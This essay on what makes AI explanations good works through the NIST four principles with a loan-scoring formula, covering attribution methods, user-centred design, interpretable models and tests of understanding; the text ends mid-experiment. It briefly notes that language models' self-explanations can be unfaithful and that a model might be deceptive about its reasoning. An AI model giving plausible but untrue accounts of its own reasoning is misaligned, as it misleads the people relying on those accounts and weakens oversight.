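# What makes an AI explanation good: understandable to its users, faithful to the system, and open about the system's limits

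## The four NIST principles and the terms they use

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. Many of the most accurate systems are too complex even for experts to follow, and some AI systems now contribute to medical diagnoses, loan decisions and recommendations on jail sentences. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation add legal pressure by calling for information about the reasoning behind certain decisions, including automated ones.

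Researchers have built many techniques for producing explanations, but they agree less on what makes one explanation better than another. In September 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021; NISTIR 8312), which proposes four principles for any system that is meant to be explainable. NIST is a measurement institute, and the report describes these non-binding principles as a roadmap for later work on measuring explanations. It also grants that some AI systems may need no explanation at all.

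The NIST paper's introduction argues that an explanation should be human-centered, because humans consume it. People should be able to understand it, and it should correctly reflect how the system generated its output. The system should also indicate when it is operating outside its designed conditions, to foster confidence in explanations.

In the introduction, Phillips and colleagues give a reason for the first step of this argument and a purpose for the last, but they only assert the middle two. They give reasons for those later, in a discussion of risk: people may ignore an explanation that means nothing to them, and an inaccurate one can mislead them, as when software directs a forensic face examiner to the wrong parts of a face. The four steps also don't match the four principles. No principle is specifically about human-centeredness, and the authors take the first principle, that there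 be an explanation at all, for granted.

Phillips and colleagues define explanation, output and process before they state the principles. An explanation is any evidence, support or reasoning offered about a system's output or process. The output is the outcome of a task or the action a system takes in performing it, such as a loan approval or refusal, a list of films, or the steering of a car. The process is everything that underlies the output, including the system's procedures, design and workflow, its documentation, and information about the data used to build it. The definitions are deliberately broad and cover all AI techniques, not only machine learning, so they also apply to a fixed formula for scoring loan applications.

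### A loan score as the worked example

Suppose a lender computes

Score = 600 + 2 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 40 × missed payments

where income is in thousands of dollars a year and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on debt payments. The lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more. An applicant with an income of 45, a debt ratio of 30 and one missed payment scores 600 + 90 − 90 − 40 = 560, and the lender refuses the loan.

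One way to explain the refusal is to compare this applicant with someone who passed. A reference applicant with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 20 and no missed payments scores 640, so the explanation has to account for a gap of 80 points.

| | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Points per unit | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 45 | 50 | +2 | 10 |
| Debt ratio (percent) | 30 | 20 | −3 | 30 |
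| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −40 | 40 |
| Score | 560 | 640 | | 80 |

### What each principle asks for

Under the first principle, Explanation, a system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both. The principle sets no standard for the quality of explanations. A refusal letter from the lender that said only "see our scoring policy" would probably satisfy it, as long as the policy existed.

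The second principle, Meaningful, is the first to address the quality of an explanation. It requires the explanation to be understandable to its intended consumers. Whether it meets this requirement depends on the audience as well as the explanation. The table above may be clear to a loan officer but baffling to an applicant who has never heard of a debt ratio.

Under the third principle, Explanation Accuracy, an explanation must correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Other researchers call this faithfulness or fidelity. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output itself is right. If the refused applicant would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but the table is still a faithful account of how the lender made it. An explanation can also be wrong when the decision is right. In *Four Principles of Explainable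 AI as Applied to Biometrics*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) describe a system that correctly identifies a car and explains that the object is the right size and has four wheels, when in fact the system had matched it to a car in its training data. That explanation is false, but it has plausibility, meaning that it convinces people.

The fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, is that a system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed and only when it is confident enough in its output. In its fuller discussion, NIST describes the principle as identifying cases that fall outside these limits. Its example is a classifier of bird species. A picture of an apple is outside the classifier's domain. If a picture shows a bird but is too blurred for the system to name the species, the system should report only that it found a bird and cannot identify it. The loan formula has neither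 safeguard. A student with an income of 10, no debts and no missed payments scores 620 and gets the loan, even if the payment record is clean only because the student has never borrowed.

Phillips and colleagues treat the first principle, Explanation, as a precondition and the other three as "fundamental properties of those explanations". This is right for Meaningful and Explanation Accuracy, since there has to be an explanation before anyone can understand it or check it. It fits Knowledge Limits less well, because that principle's definition concerns when a system may operate. A lender could meet it by passing every unusual application to a human officer without telling the applicant. The principle is tied to explanations by the notice that a limit has been reached. For example, Phillips and colleagues count a message that a picture contains no bird as both an answer and an explanation.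 But the requirement to stop applies to the system itself, and would make sense even if the system explained nothing.

A more recent list suggests that this fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, is also the least widely shared. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) draws on earlier work in software engineering, without citing NIST, to list nine requirements for systems that explain themselves. "Producibility" (the system has some means of producing an explanation) matches the first NIST principle. "Understandability", together with requirements on presentation and content, matches the second. "Correctness" matches the third but is much stricter, because the explanation must be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context. "Goodness" combines correctness with a measurable gain in understanding, and "timing" concerns whether the explanation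 comes before, during or after the event. "Scope" refers to whether an explanation covers a single case or the system in general. None of the nine matches Knowledge Limits. The closest is a requirement that the system's operating context can be modelled. Such a model might reveal that the system had left the conditions it was built for, but nothing on the list requires the system to report this or to stop. Leue and colleagues say that their set is incomplete, so the omission is only a weak argument against the principle. It does fit with NIST's own review of earlier proposals, which identifies their common ground as whether an explanation exists, how meaningful it is and how accurate or complete it is.

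### How the wording changed

The principles had two earlier versions. The first was the biometrics paper of February 2020, which Phillips and Przybocki wrote with face recognition in mind. The paper called for evidence or reasons for all decisions, and its second principle was called "Interpretable". Its one-line definition of Explanation Accuracy nearly repeated the line above it, about explanations being understandable to users. Only the later discussion makes clear that the principle concerns how the system reached its conclusion.

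On August 18, 2020, Phillips, Hahn and three colleagues (2020) published a general version as *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*. NIST presented the draft as the start of a conversation and took public comments until October 15. Phillips said at the time that nobody yet knew the right benchmarks for explainability. Amy Yates and Kristen Greene joined as authors for the final report.

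Some of the changes between the draft and the final version are important. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* and the extract in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* both show that the draft called for evidence or reasons for "all outputs". The final version says "outputs and/or processes". Under the draft, the lender had to give a reason for each refusal and each approval. Under the final wording, a general description of how the scoring works could be enough, and the refused applicant might never learn how much the missed payment counted against them. The final version also changed "deliver" to "delivers or contains", which allows for a model that people can open and read for themselves.

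The draft also called for explanations that "individual users" could understand, which the final report changed to "intended consumer(s)". The new phrase can include loan applicants, whom the old one arguably left out because the loan officer is the one who uses the scoring system. But someone has to decide who the intended consumers are, and a lender could choose auditors rather than applicants. The change seems to have been made hastily, since the final report's abstract still has "individual users".

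The draft also defined an output more narrowly, as the result of a query, while the final definition includes actions. Thomas Boggs of Leidos had pointed out in a public comment that the draft definition would leave out most of what a self-driving car does. The argument that explanations should be human-centered appears to be a late addition, since it is missing from the draft introduction that ComplexDiscovery reprinted.

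### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly. Small decision trees and regression formulas are the usual examples, and the loan score is another. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that a simple model is its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. Systems like large neural networks are too complex to read this way, so people rely on post-hoc explanations. A separate step produces these, often by feeding the system chosen inputs and recording the outputs.

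Feature attributions are the most common post-hoc explanations. They give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method, runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the input, fits a simple model to the outputs, and takes the contributions from that simple model. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the expected output, and averages the results over every possible order.

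For a linear formula like the loan score the order makes no difference. Raising the debt ratio from 20 to 30 costs 30 points whatever the income and the payment record may be. If the features are also independent of one another, SHAP reduces to a short expression:

contribution of a feature = its weight × (the applicant's value − the average value)

When the reference applicant replaces the average, the income term is 2 × (45 − 50) = −10, the debt term is −3 × (30 − 20) = −30, and the missed-payment term is −40 × (1 − 0) = −40. These are the shares in the table, with a minus sign because they lower the score.

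The choice of reference is therefore part of the explanation. *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines attributions as adding up to the difference between the output and a reference output, typically the average output or the output for a chosen baseline input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the baseline version, which switches the applicant's values to those of the reference. If we compare the refused applicant with a different successful one, who has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 10 and one missed payment, and who scores 630, the gap is 70 points. Income accounts for 10 of those points, debt for 60 and the missed payment for none. Debt is now the main reason for the refusal, though the formula and the applicant have not changed.

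The same thing happens in more realistic models. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records, including those of an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When they used passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27 percent of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. According to the paper, Regulation B, the US rule on explaining credit refusals, describes comparisons both with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants. A lender therefore has some choice over which reason to list first, and a faithful explanation should include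 the comparison used.

When the input is an image, the features are pixels. A saliency map colors each pixel, or highlights a region, according to how much it contributed to the classification. If a system labels an image "dog", a viewer can use the map to see whether the label was based on the dog or on the lawn behind it.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. The refused applicant is 40 points short. A clean payment record, an income of 65, or an income of 50 with a debt ratio of 20 would each have closed the gap. There are usually many such explanations, and a system often gives only one, ideally a case close to the original. The lender can give any of them without disclosing the formula.

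The 2021 report does not discuss self-explanations, which are accounts that language models write of their own answers. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) contrast these with methods such as LIME, in which an outside procedure probes the model. They judge self-explanations highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness. Suppose the lender asks a language model to assess the same application, and the model refuses it and writes that the missed payment was decisive. The applicant would find that explanation easy to follow, and it agrees with the table. It could still be untrue of the language model, which might have given the same answer without the missed payment.

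## Why explanations should be designed for the people who use them

The NIST report justifies human-centered explanations in a single clause, which says that humans consume them. Phillips and colleagues give the rest of the argument elsewhere in the report. The full argument has four steps.

1. People consume explanations.
2. People differ in what they know, in their role, and in what they need an explanation for.
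3. An explanation that fails its audience fails its purpose.
4. Therefore we can judge how good an explanation is only in relation to an audience.

People differ, and Phillips and colleagues add that the same person's needs change with experience of a task or system. Whether an explanation that fails its audience also fails its purpose depends on what the purpose is. The NIST report opens with one author's father, a cancer patient who trusted his treatment because his oncologist had explained it and answered his questions. But if an explanation's only purpose is to produce trust, it can succeed without informing anyone. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2019 experiment by Eiband and others in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. The case for designing explanations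 for their users therefore needs a purpose that an empty explanation cannot serve, such as helping users decide whether to accept an output or work out what to do next.

### Whose questions an explanation answers

Even a formula as small as the loan score has several audiences, and they would ask different things about it.

| Audience | Likely question | An explanation that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
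| Applicant | Why did you refuse me, and what could I change? | One missed payment cost 40 points, and the score was 40 points short |
| Loan officer | Does the score reflect what I know about this person? | The three inputs and their weights |
| Developer | Does the formula go wrong for unusual applicants? | Worked scores for many cases, including people who have never borrowed |
| Regulator | Do the lender's criteria comply with the law? | Documentation of the formula and the data behind it |

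The four steps don't favor the applicant over the others, so a technical manual written for auditors would be enough to meet them. To show that explanations should also serve applicants, we have to add the premise that people affected by a decision must be able to contest it. Some laws already grant this right for automated credit decisions. An applicant who learns that a missed payment lowered their score by 40 points can reply that the bank recorded it by mistake, but they would have nothing to dispute if they learned only that the score was 560. Most applicants have no training in credit scoring, so the explanation has to make sense to lay people.

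This premise is open to two objections. First, a lawyer or debt adviser could contest the decision on the applicant's behalf, in which case the adviser would need to understand the explanation. This weakens the case for making explanations understandable to laypeople, though applicants would still need to understand enough to see that they might have a case to take to an adviser. Second, Babic and Cohen (2023) go further, arguing in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* that current approaches to explainability cannot guide people's actions and plans or reveal the actual reasons for an output, so explainability should not be a moral requirement, and still less a legal one.

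This second objection does not apply to the loan formula, because the formula's weights are the actual reasons for the decision and an applicant can calculate what to change. It applies more to a post-hoc explanation of a system that nobody can read. Given such an explanation, an applicant might spend months paying off debts that had played little part in the refusal. An explanation meant to let people contest decisions has to be faithful as well as understandable.

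### What people ask for when they ask why

Designers who know their audience still have to work out what to tell it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Miller argued that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will be useful to lay users. Miller instead surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another.

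The main finding of Miller's survey is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, which Miller calls the foil. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and others showed people two colliding balls and asked what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed that people's gaze followed the path one ball would have taken. This is evidence that people judge causes by imagining an alternative, but not that they want explanations to mention it.

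Explanations are also selective, in that people seldom expect a complete list of causes and pick one or two, often with some bias. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that labels pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but legs are enough to answer the question. If the user asks why the animal could not be an octopus, legs are no longer enough, and the system has to disclose that it classifies only arthropods.

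Two further findings are that explanations are social, so a good explainer takes account of what the listener already knows, and that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. "Applicants like you often default" would be a poor answer to the refused applicant, even if true, unless the lender could also say why those applicants default.

These findings can guide the choice of reference applicant, which determines whether the missed payment or the debt counts as the main reason for the refusal. Miller's work suggests using the comparison the applicant has in mind. Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me when you approved my colleague, who also missed a payment?" needs a reference applicant who also missed one. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds a practical advantage, drawn from the philosopher Peter Lipton, which is that whoever answers a contrastive question needs to know only how the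 two cases differ, not every cause of the outcome.

However, the comparison the applicant asks about is not always the most useful one. The comparison with the colleague is faithful to the system and answers the question, but it leaves out that a clean payment record alone would have been enough to get the loan.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller extends it to machines partly because de Graaf and Malle argue that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. This is a plausible prediction rather than an observed result.

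*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) provides some more direct evidence from a clinical project whose developers were building a system to estimate the risk of cerebral palsy. They first showed clinicians only the predictions, to see what questions they would ask. The clinicians wanted to compare the system's assessment with their own, whereas the developers had assumed they would want technical explanations of how the model worked. In one case, a clinician who had seen signs of the condition went to the point in the recording where they appeared, and the group compared what they had noticed with what the system had detected. This was one team and one tool, but it supports Miller's warning about relying on developers' intuitions.

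### Detail, interaction and format

Two of the three elements NIST uses to describe an explanation's style are its level of detail and its format. The level of detail can range from a single line, such as a message that a system has slowed because of overheating, to a full report. The format can be a graph or image, written or spoken words, or an alarm. Sirens and flashing lights can reach people who are not paying attention.

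The third element is the degree of interaction. A declarative explanation answers a fixed question, as a standard refusal letter does. In a one-way interaction, the person chooses the question. For example, the lender might offer a web page where applicants enter a different income and see the new score. In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask the person questions.

Phillips and colleagues give two contrasting examples. The US National Weather Service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" combines an instruction with a very short explanation. It doesn't say why forecasters issued the warning, so it would rate poorly for accuracy on some measures, but a wide audience can understand it at once and take shelter. NIST acknowledges that a little more information might help with people who have learned to ignore false alarms. Someone debugging a system may want a long, technical account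 of its internal steps, and has time to read it and ask questions. Neither explanation would be useful to the other's audience, which is consistent with the fourth step of the argument.

In 2021, NIST researchers wrote that, to their knowledge, two-way interactions did not yet exist. Even Miller's imaginary arthropod system only answers questions. Language models have since made two-way conversations common. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should act like a teacher, learning what the user understands and helping the user understand the model better. They accept that this may sacrifice completeness, and that it is less suitable for high-stakes safety work in which the model might be deceptive.

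The value of such a conversation depends on what the language model is explaining. If the lender used the model to explain decisions made by the loan formula, it could ask which other applicant the person has in mind, run the formula on both cases and report the difference. Anyone could check the numbers against the formula. If the language model made the lending decision itself, there would be no formula to check against. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale need not reflect the computation that produced an answer. It also points out that the explanation depends on the course of the conversation. Two applicants with identical figures could ask different questions and get different reasons, which makes such explanations hard to reproduce or compare in tests.

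Language models now read explanations too, which complicates the first step of the argument, that "humans consume them." A refused applicant can paste the lender's letter into a chatbot and ask what it means, and some researchers test explanations on models instead of people. The applicant is still the letter's final audience, but the lender can now make it longer and more technical because the chatbot will simplify it, possibly introducing errors. In other cases no person reads the explanation, as when one program checks another's stated reasons to decide whether to let it continue. The quality of such an explanation still depends on its audience, but human consumption is no longer a reason to make it human-centered. There would have to be another reason, such as a need for people to be able to inspect the exchange later.

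### Whether every system needs an explanation

The four steps concern how good an explanation is, but they don't settle whether a system should have one. Google (2020) raised this question in its comments on the NIST draft, which it read as assuming that all AI systems need to be explainable and that every explanation should meet all four principles. Google noted that people who dislike a film recommendation can scroll past it and may not care why they got it. It wanted the principles to apply in proportion to a system's risks and the needs of the people involved.

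Google also objected to the draft's requirement that systems give reasons for every output. It argued that a general account of a system, such as a model card, can sometimes be more useful. A model card describes a model's design, limitations, appropriate uses and risks. When a system causes harm, it said, outside experts could analyze the particular output afterwards. Google added that detailed explanations can expose trade secrets and private data or help people game a system, and that a literal account of a model with billions of parameters would be incomprehensible.

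The final report is closer to Google's position than the draft was on several of these points, though other commenters may have asked for the same changes. It limits the principles to systems that are "intended or required to be explainable", now allows for general accounts, and includes a model card among its examples of declarative explanations. It also discusses the exposure of proprietary details and raises the question of how many explanations a user would need to understand the system. One is enough for the loan score, because dividing each feature's share of the gap by the difference between the two applicants gives the weights of 2, 3 and 40, and the refused applicant's score of 560 then gives the constant of 600.

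Google had said that loan applications may require closer adherence to the principles. None of the four principles in NIST's final wording mentions risk. They let a lender offer a general explanation just as readily as a film service, so NIST conceded more on this point than Google had asked for.

It is sensible to make explanations proportionate to a system's risk, but that risk can change with circumstances. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Air quality readings are of mild interest on most days, but during a wildfire people use them to decide whether to go outside.

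### Tested performance instead of explanation

A stronger challenge concerns high-stakes systems. Many medical AI systems are black boxes, meaning people cannot follow how they work, either because the systems are too complex or because their owners keep them secret. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* examines three responses: explain the black box, rely on its tested reliability, or build an interpretable model instead.

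The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 for putting tested performance ahead of interpretability. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarizes his argument before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. In his view, it matters more to patients that a treatment works than that their doctor can say why, and choosing an interpretable system that is less accurate than a black box puts them at risk. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that offset the risk.

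Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that an accurate system does not necessarily benefit patients. A clinician has to interpret the system's diagnosis and may reject it. Experts in particular tend to reject algorithms they perceive as opaque, even when following them would lead to better results. In a study by Cai and others, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious regions for them to examine, and said it did not have to be very accurate. But clinicians' preferences are disputed. *To explain or not to explain?* sets out the opposite view, that clinicians care more about trustworthy sources and validated performance than about how a system produces its outputs.

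The reply works against anyone who would choose a system on accuracy alone. It is weaker against London's main point, because whether clinicians do better with an interpretable system also needs to be tested. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommends this kind of test, comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same.

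Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy. Developers should test medical systems thoroughly anyway, and explanations can help them discard implausible models before an expensive trial. Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs. A radiography machine may be a better comparison, since only specialists are allowed to operate it and they need some knowledge of how it works. The analogy is good, but the operator's knowledge is about the machine and its failures in general. That supports Google's general accounts more than a separate explanation for each patient.

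In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that explanations for individual patients do what their supporters hope. According to Cinà and colleagues, they argue that clinicians often cannot tell whether an explanation of a single case is sensible, and fall back on intuition. Ghassemi still considers explanations useful for auditing systems and monitoring them for flaws and bias, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. The criticism is therefore partly about who uses the explanations, since current methods may serve the people who check a system better than those who use it at the bedside.

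Cinà and colleagues answer that the problem depends on the type of data. When a saliency map highlights a kidney, the clinician sees a kidney but cannot know whether the model recognized one, because single pixels have no meaning. A patient's glucose level has meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. The loan score's inputs, like glucose levels, have meanings that a person can judge.

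### Interpretable models instead of explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable but concludes, unlike London, that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. London's argument relies heavily on the assumption that such models are less accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it led the team to errors in the data.

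Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well, while COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people make typing errors in 1 percent of entries, and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 3 percent for the loan score's three inputs. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who does not know this cannot allow for it properly, but could see the omission in a readable model.

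Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model indeed cannot reproduce it in full, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, "The missed payment lowered the score by 40 points" is true of the loan score, though it does not explain how income counts. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring add that even approximate explanations can help, citing a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency maps than with the black-box system alone.

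The case for interpretable models is strongest for decisions like the loan decision, where the inputs are few and meaningful. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks might require a black box, but had not come across one in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Interpretability is harder to achieve with images, though Rudin maintains that developers can build some of it into image models without losing accuracy. Nobody has a readable formula that can do what a large language model does.

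When an interpretable model is available, it guarantees a faithful explanation to anyone who can read it. Rudin describes interpretability as specific to a domain, and a defendant may understand little of a model that a judge can read.

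## What it means for a lay user to understand an explanation, and how that is tested

NIST's Meaningful principle requires explanations to be understandable, but Phillips and colleagues do not define "understand" and describe measuring it as ongoing work. A practical definition of understandability is how far an explanation gives its intended audience abilities they need and would otherwise lack. Lay users mainly need to be able to predict what the system will do, say roughly how it works, notice when it has probably made a mistake, and act on its decision or contest it. For the loan score, questions like the following would test these abilities.

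| Ability | Question for the refused applicant | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | Would someone with your income and one missed payment, but a debt ratio of 10, get the loan? | Yes |
| State the rule | Which costs more, one missed payment or ten percentage points of extra debt? | The missed payment, by 40 points to 30 |
| Spot an error | Whom might the formula score too highly? | Someone with a clean record only because they have never borrowed |
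| Act or contest | What could you dispute? | The missed payment, if the bank recorded it by mistake |

### Predicting the next applicant's result

The applicant in the first question has an income of 45, a debt ratio of 10 and one missed payment. The score is 600 + 90 − 30 − 40 = 620, so the lender approves the loan. Someone can work this out if they have learned that debt and the missed payment caused the first refusal, lowering the score by 30 and 40 points compared with the reference applicant. Ten percentage points of debt lowered the score by 30, so a debt ratio 20 percentage points lower raises it by 60, more than the 40 points the first applicant lacked. Even without the numbers, they would expect this applicant to do better. Someone who has heard only "low income" will predict another refusal, because the income is the same.

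"Low income" is true in the sense that an income of 65 would have got the first applicant the loan, but it is a poor explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict the effect of changing anything other than income.

Correct predictions can also come from a false belief. If the lender wrongly told people that it refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 25, anyone who believed this would still correctly predict the first applicant's refusal and the approvals of the second applicant and the reference applicant. But they would wrongly predict a refusal for someone with an income of 80, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments, who scores 670. A prediction test therefore needs cases varied enough to expose false rules, and enough of them to rule out luck, because a coin toss gets half of all approvals and refusals right. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a study of a system that answers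 questions about pictures, describes how plausible but unfaithful explanations can give people a faulty mental model of a system and, with it, unwarranted trust.

Understanding an explanation is different from understanding an output or understanding a model, a distinction Timo Speith drew at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science. The seminar's report (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*) includes a summary of his talk. An applicant can fully understand the sentence "a clean payment record would have been enough" and still know very little about the formula. They might wrongly conclude that the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment, when the second applicant had missed one and was approved.

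*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes this kind of mistake, in which people draw unsupported conclusions about a model's general behavior from an explanation of one case. Its study showed participants three explanations of single cases and asked for several pieces of information, some of which the explanations could not support. This is a useful addition to a prediction test, because someone who understands an explanation should also know when it doesn't answer a question. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes preventing such mistakes by adding further explanations, starting from a list of what the original one states and what it leaves open. The paper suggests that letting users explore a model may not be enough, since access to more information does not guarantee understanding.

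### Satisfaction, trust and brevity

Researchers often measure something easier than these abilities by asking people whether an explanation satisfied them, whether they trust the system, or whether they feel they understand it. Someone could answer yes to all three and still get the second applicant's result wrong. The explanation "low income" might satisfy a refused applicant because it is simple and fits what they already believed about banks. Better understanding can also reduce satisfaction and trust. An applicant who knows the whole formula may think 40 points is a harsh penalty for one missed payment, and may trust the score less after noticing how it treats people who have never borrowed.

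A short explanation can still be hard to understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants judged four types of explanation. Researchers often praise counterfactual explanations for being simple and short, but participants found them harder to understand than feature importance or a picture of the model's decision boundaries, and wanted more detail. For example, "With an income of 65 you would have got the loan" is short and true, but an applicant may reasonably ask why the figure is 65. Length alone didn't help, however, because participants rated a description of the model's architecture similarly poorly.

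More worryingly, the same study found that the explanations that seemed easiest to people were those whose stated content they understood well but whose unstated content they understood badly. An explanation can seem easy partly because readers fill the gaps with guesses without realizing it.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much of the field relied on a "you'll know it when you see it" notion of interpretability. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

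Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. The lender could send different explanations to applicants it has refused, and record how many find mistakes in their files or qualify later. This directly tests whether the explanations serve their purpose, but it is slow and expensive, and the results may not apply to another lender. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people have written for the same task, which shows how much a good explanation could help.

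Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Volunteers might act as loan applicants and answer the questions in the table above. Researchers can recruit many more people this way and control how long they have to read. But the volunteers have no loan at stake, so they may read less carefully than someone who has just lost a house purchase.

Functionally-grounded evaluation compares models or explanations without testing them on people. Researchers use a measurable property, such as the number of inputs, to stand in for understandability. By this measure, the loan score, with three inputs, would rate as more understandable than COMPAS, with 130 or more. That rating is meaningful only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand models with fewer inputs better. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this level most appropriate for kinds of model that researchers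 have already tested on people, though it may also suit immature methods and cases where human experiments would be unethical.

The three levels are useful only if results at one level predict results at the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim treated this as an open problem and imagined a large table showing how well each explanation method helps with each real task. Researchers could search the table for the properties that matter and then test those with less effort. But every cell would need its own experiment in a real application.

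### What each kind of test can miss

In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the system's output, whether or not that output is right. For an interpretable model, this can mean doing the model's calculation by hand in a reasonable time. The test can overstate understanding because people can often predict the output from common sense. Most would guess, for example, that a lender refuses someone with five missed payments. An explanation may also give the answer away, such as by mentioning that the score came to 560. A better test is therefore to measure how much the explanation improves people's accuracy, as Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal did in a study that Phillips and colleagues describe.

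Counterfactual simulation starts from a case whose output people have already seen. In Hase and Bansal's version, people predict what the system would do if the input changed in a particular way, as in the question about the second applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim had described the reverse task, in which people say what would have to change to produce a desired output. Their version is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but it is harder to grade because many answers can be right, such as a clean payment record or an income of 65. Either version can miss people's errors about cases unlike the starting one. For example, a person might know how to get this application approved without knowing how the lender treats students.

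Tests of task performance measure how quickly and accurately people do a job with the explanation's help. In an example from the NIST report, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with and without a machine's explanations. Performance matters more in practice than prediction, but it is weaker evidence of understanding because people can do well by copying a good system's answers. Comparing performance with and without explanations, as the healthcare editorial recommends, helps to distinguish understanding from copying.

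Rating scales are the easiest test to run. Robert Hoffman and others developed an Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and researchers can also ask people how hard an explanation was to follow or have them choose the better of two. These methods measure how an explanation seems to people, so an explanation can score well without teaching them anything. Isaac Lage and others recorded accuracy, response time and perceived difficulty together to avoid relying on any single measure.

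### Simulating a model and noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people understand a model better when it has few inputs and visible workings. They ran four experiments with 3,800 lay people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices, mostly at the level of Manhattan's Upper West Side, with the help of a linear formula much like the loan score. The simpler version was

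Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw this formula, and others saw a longer one with eight inputs. Two other groups saw the same models with the workings hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions agreed for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

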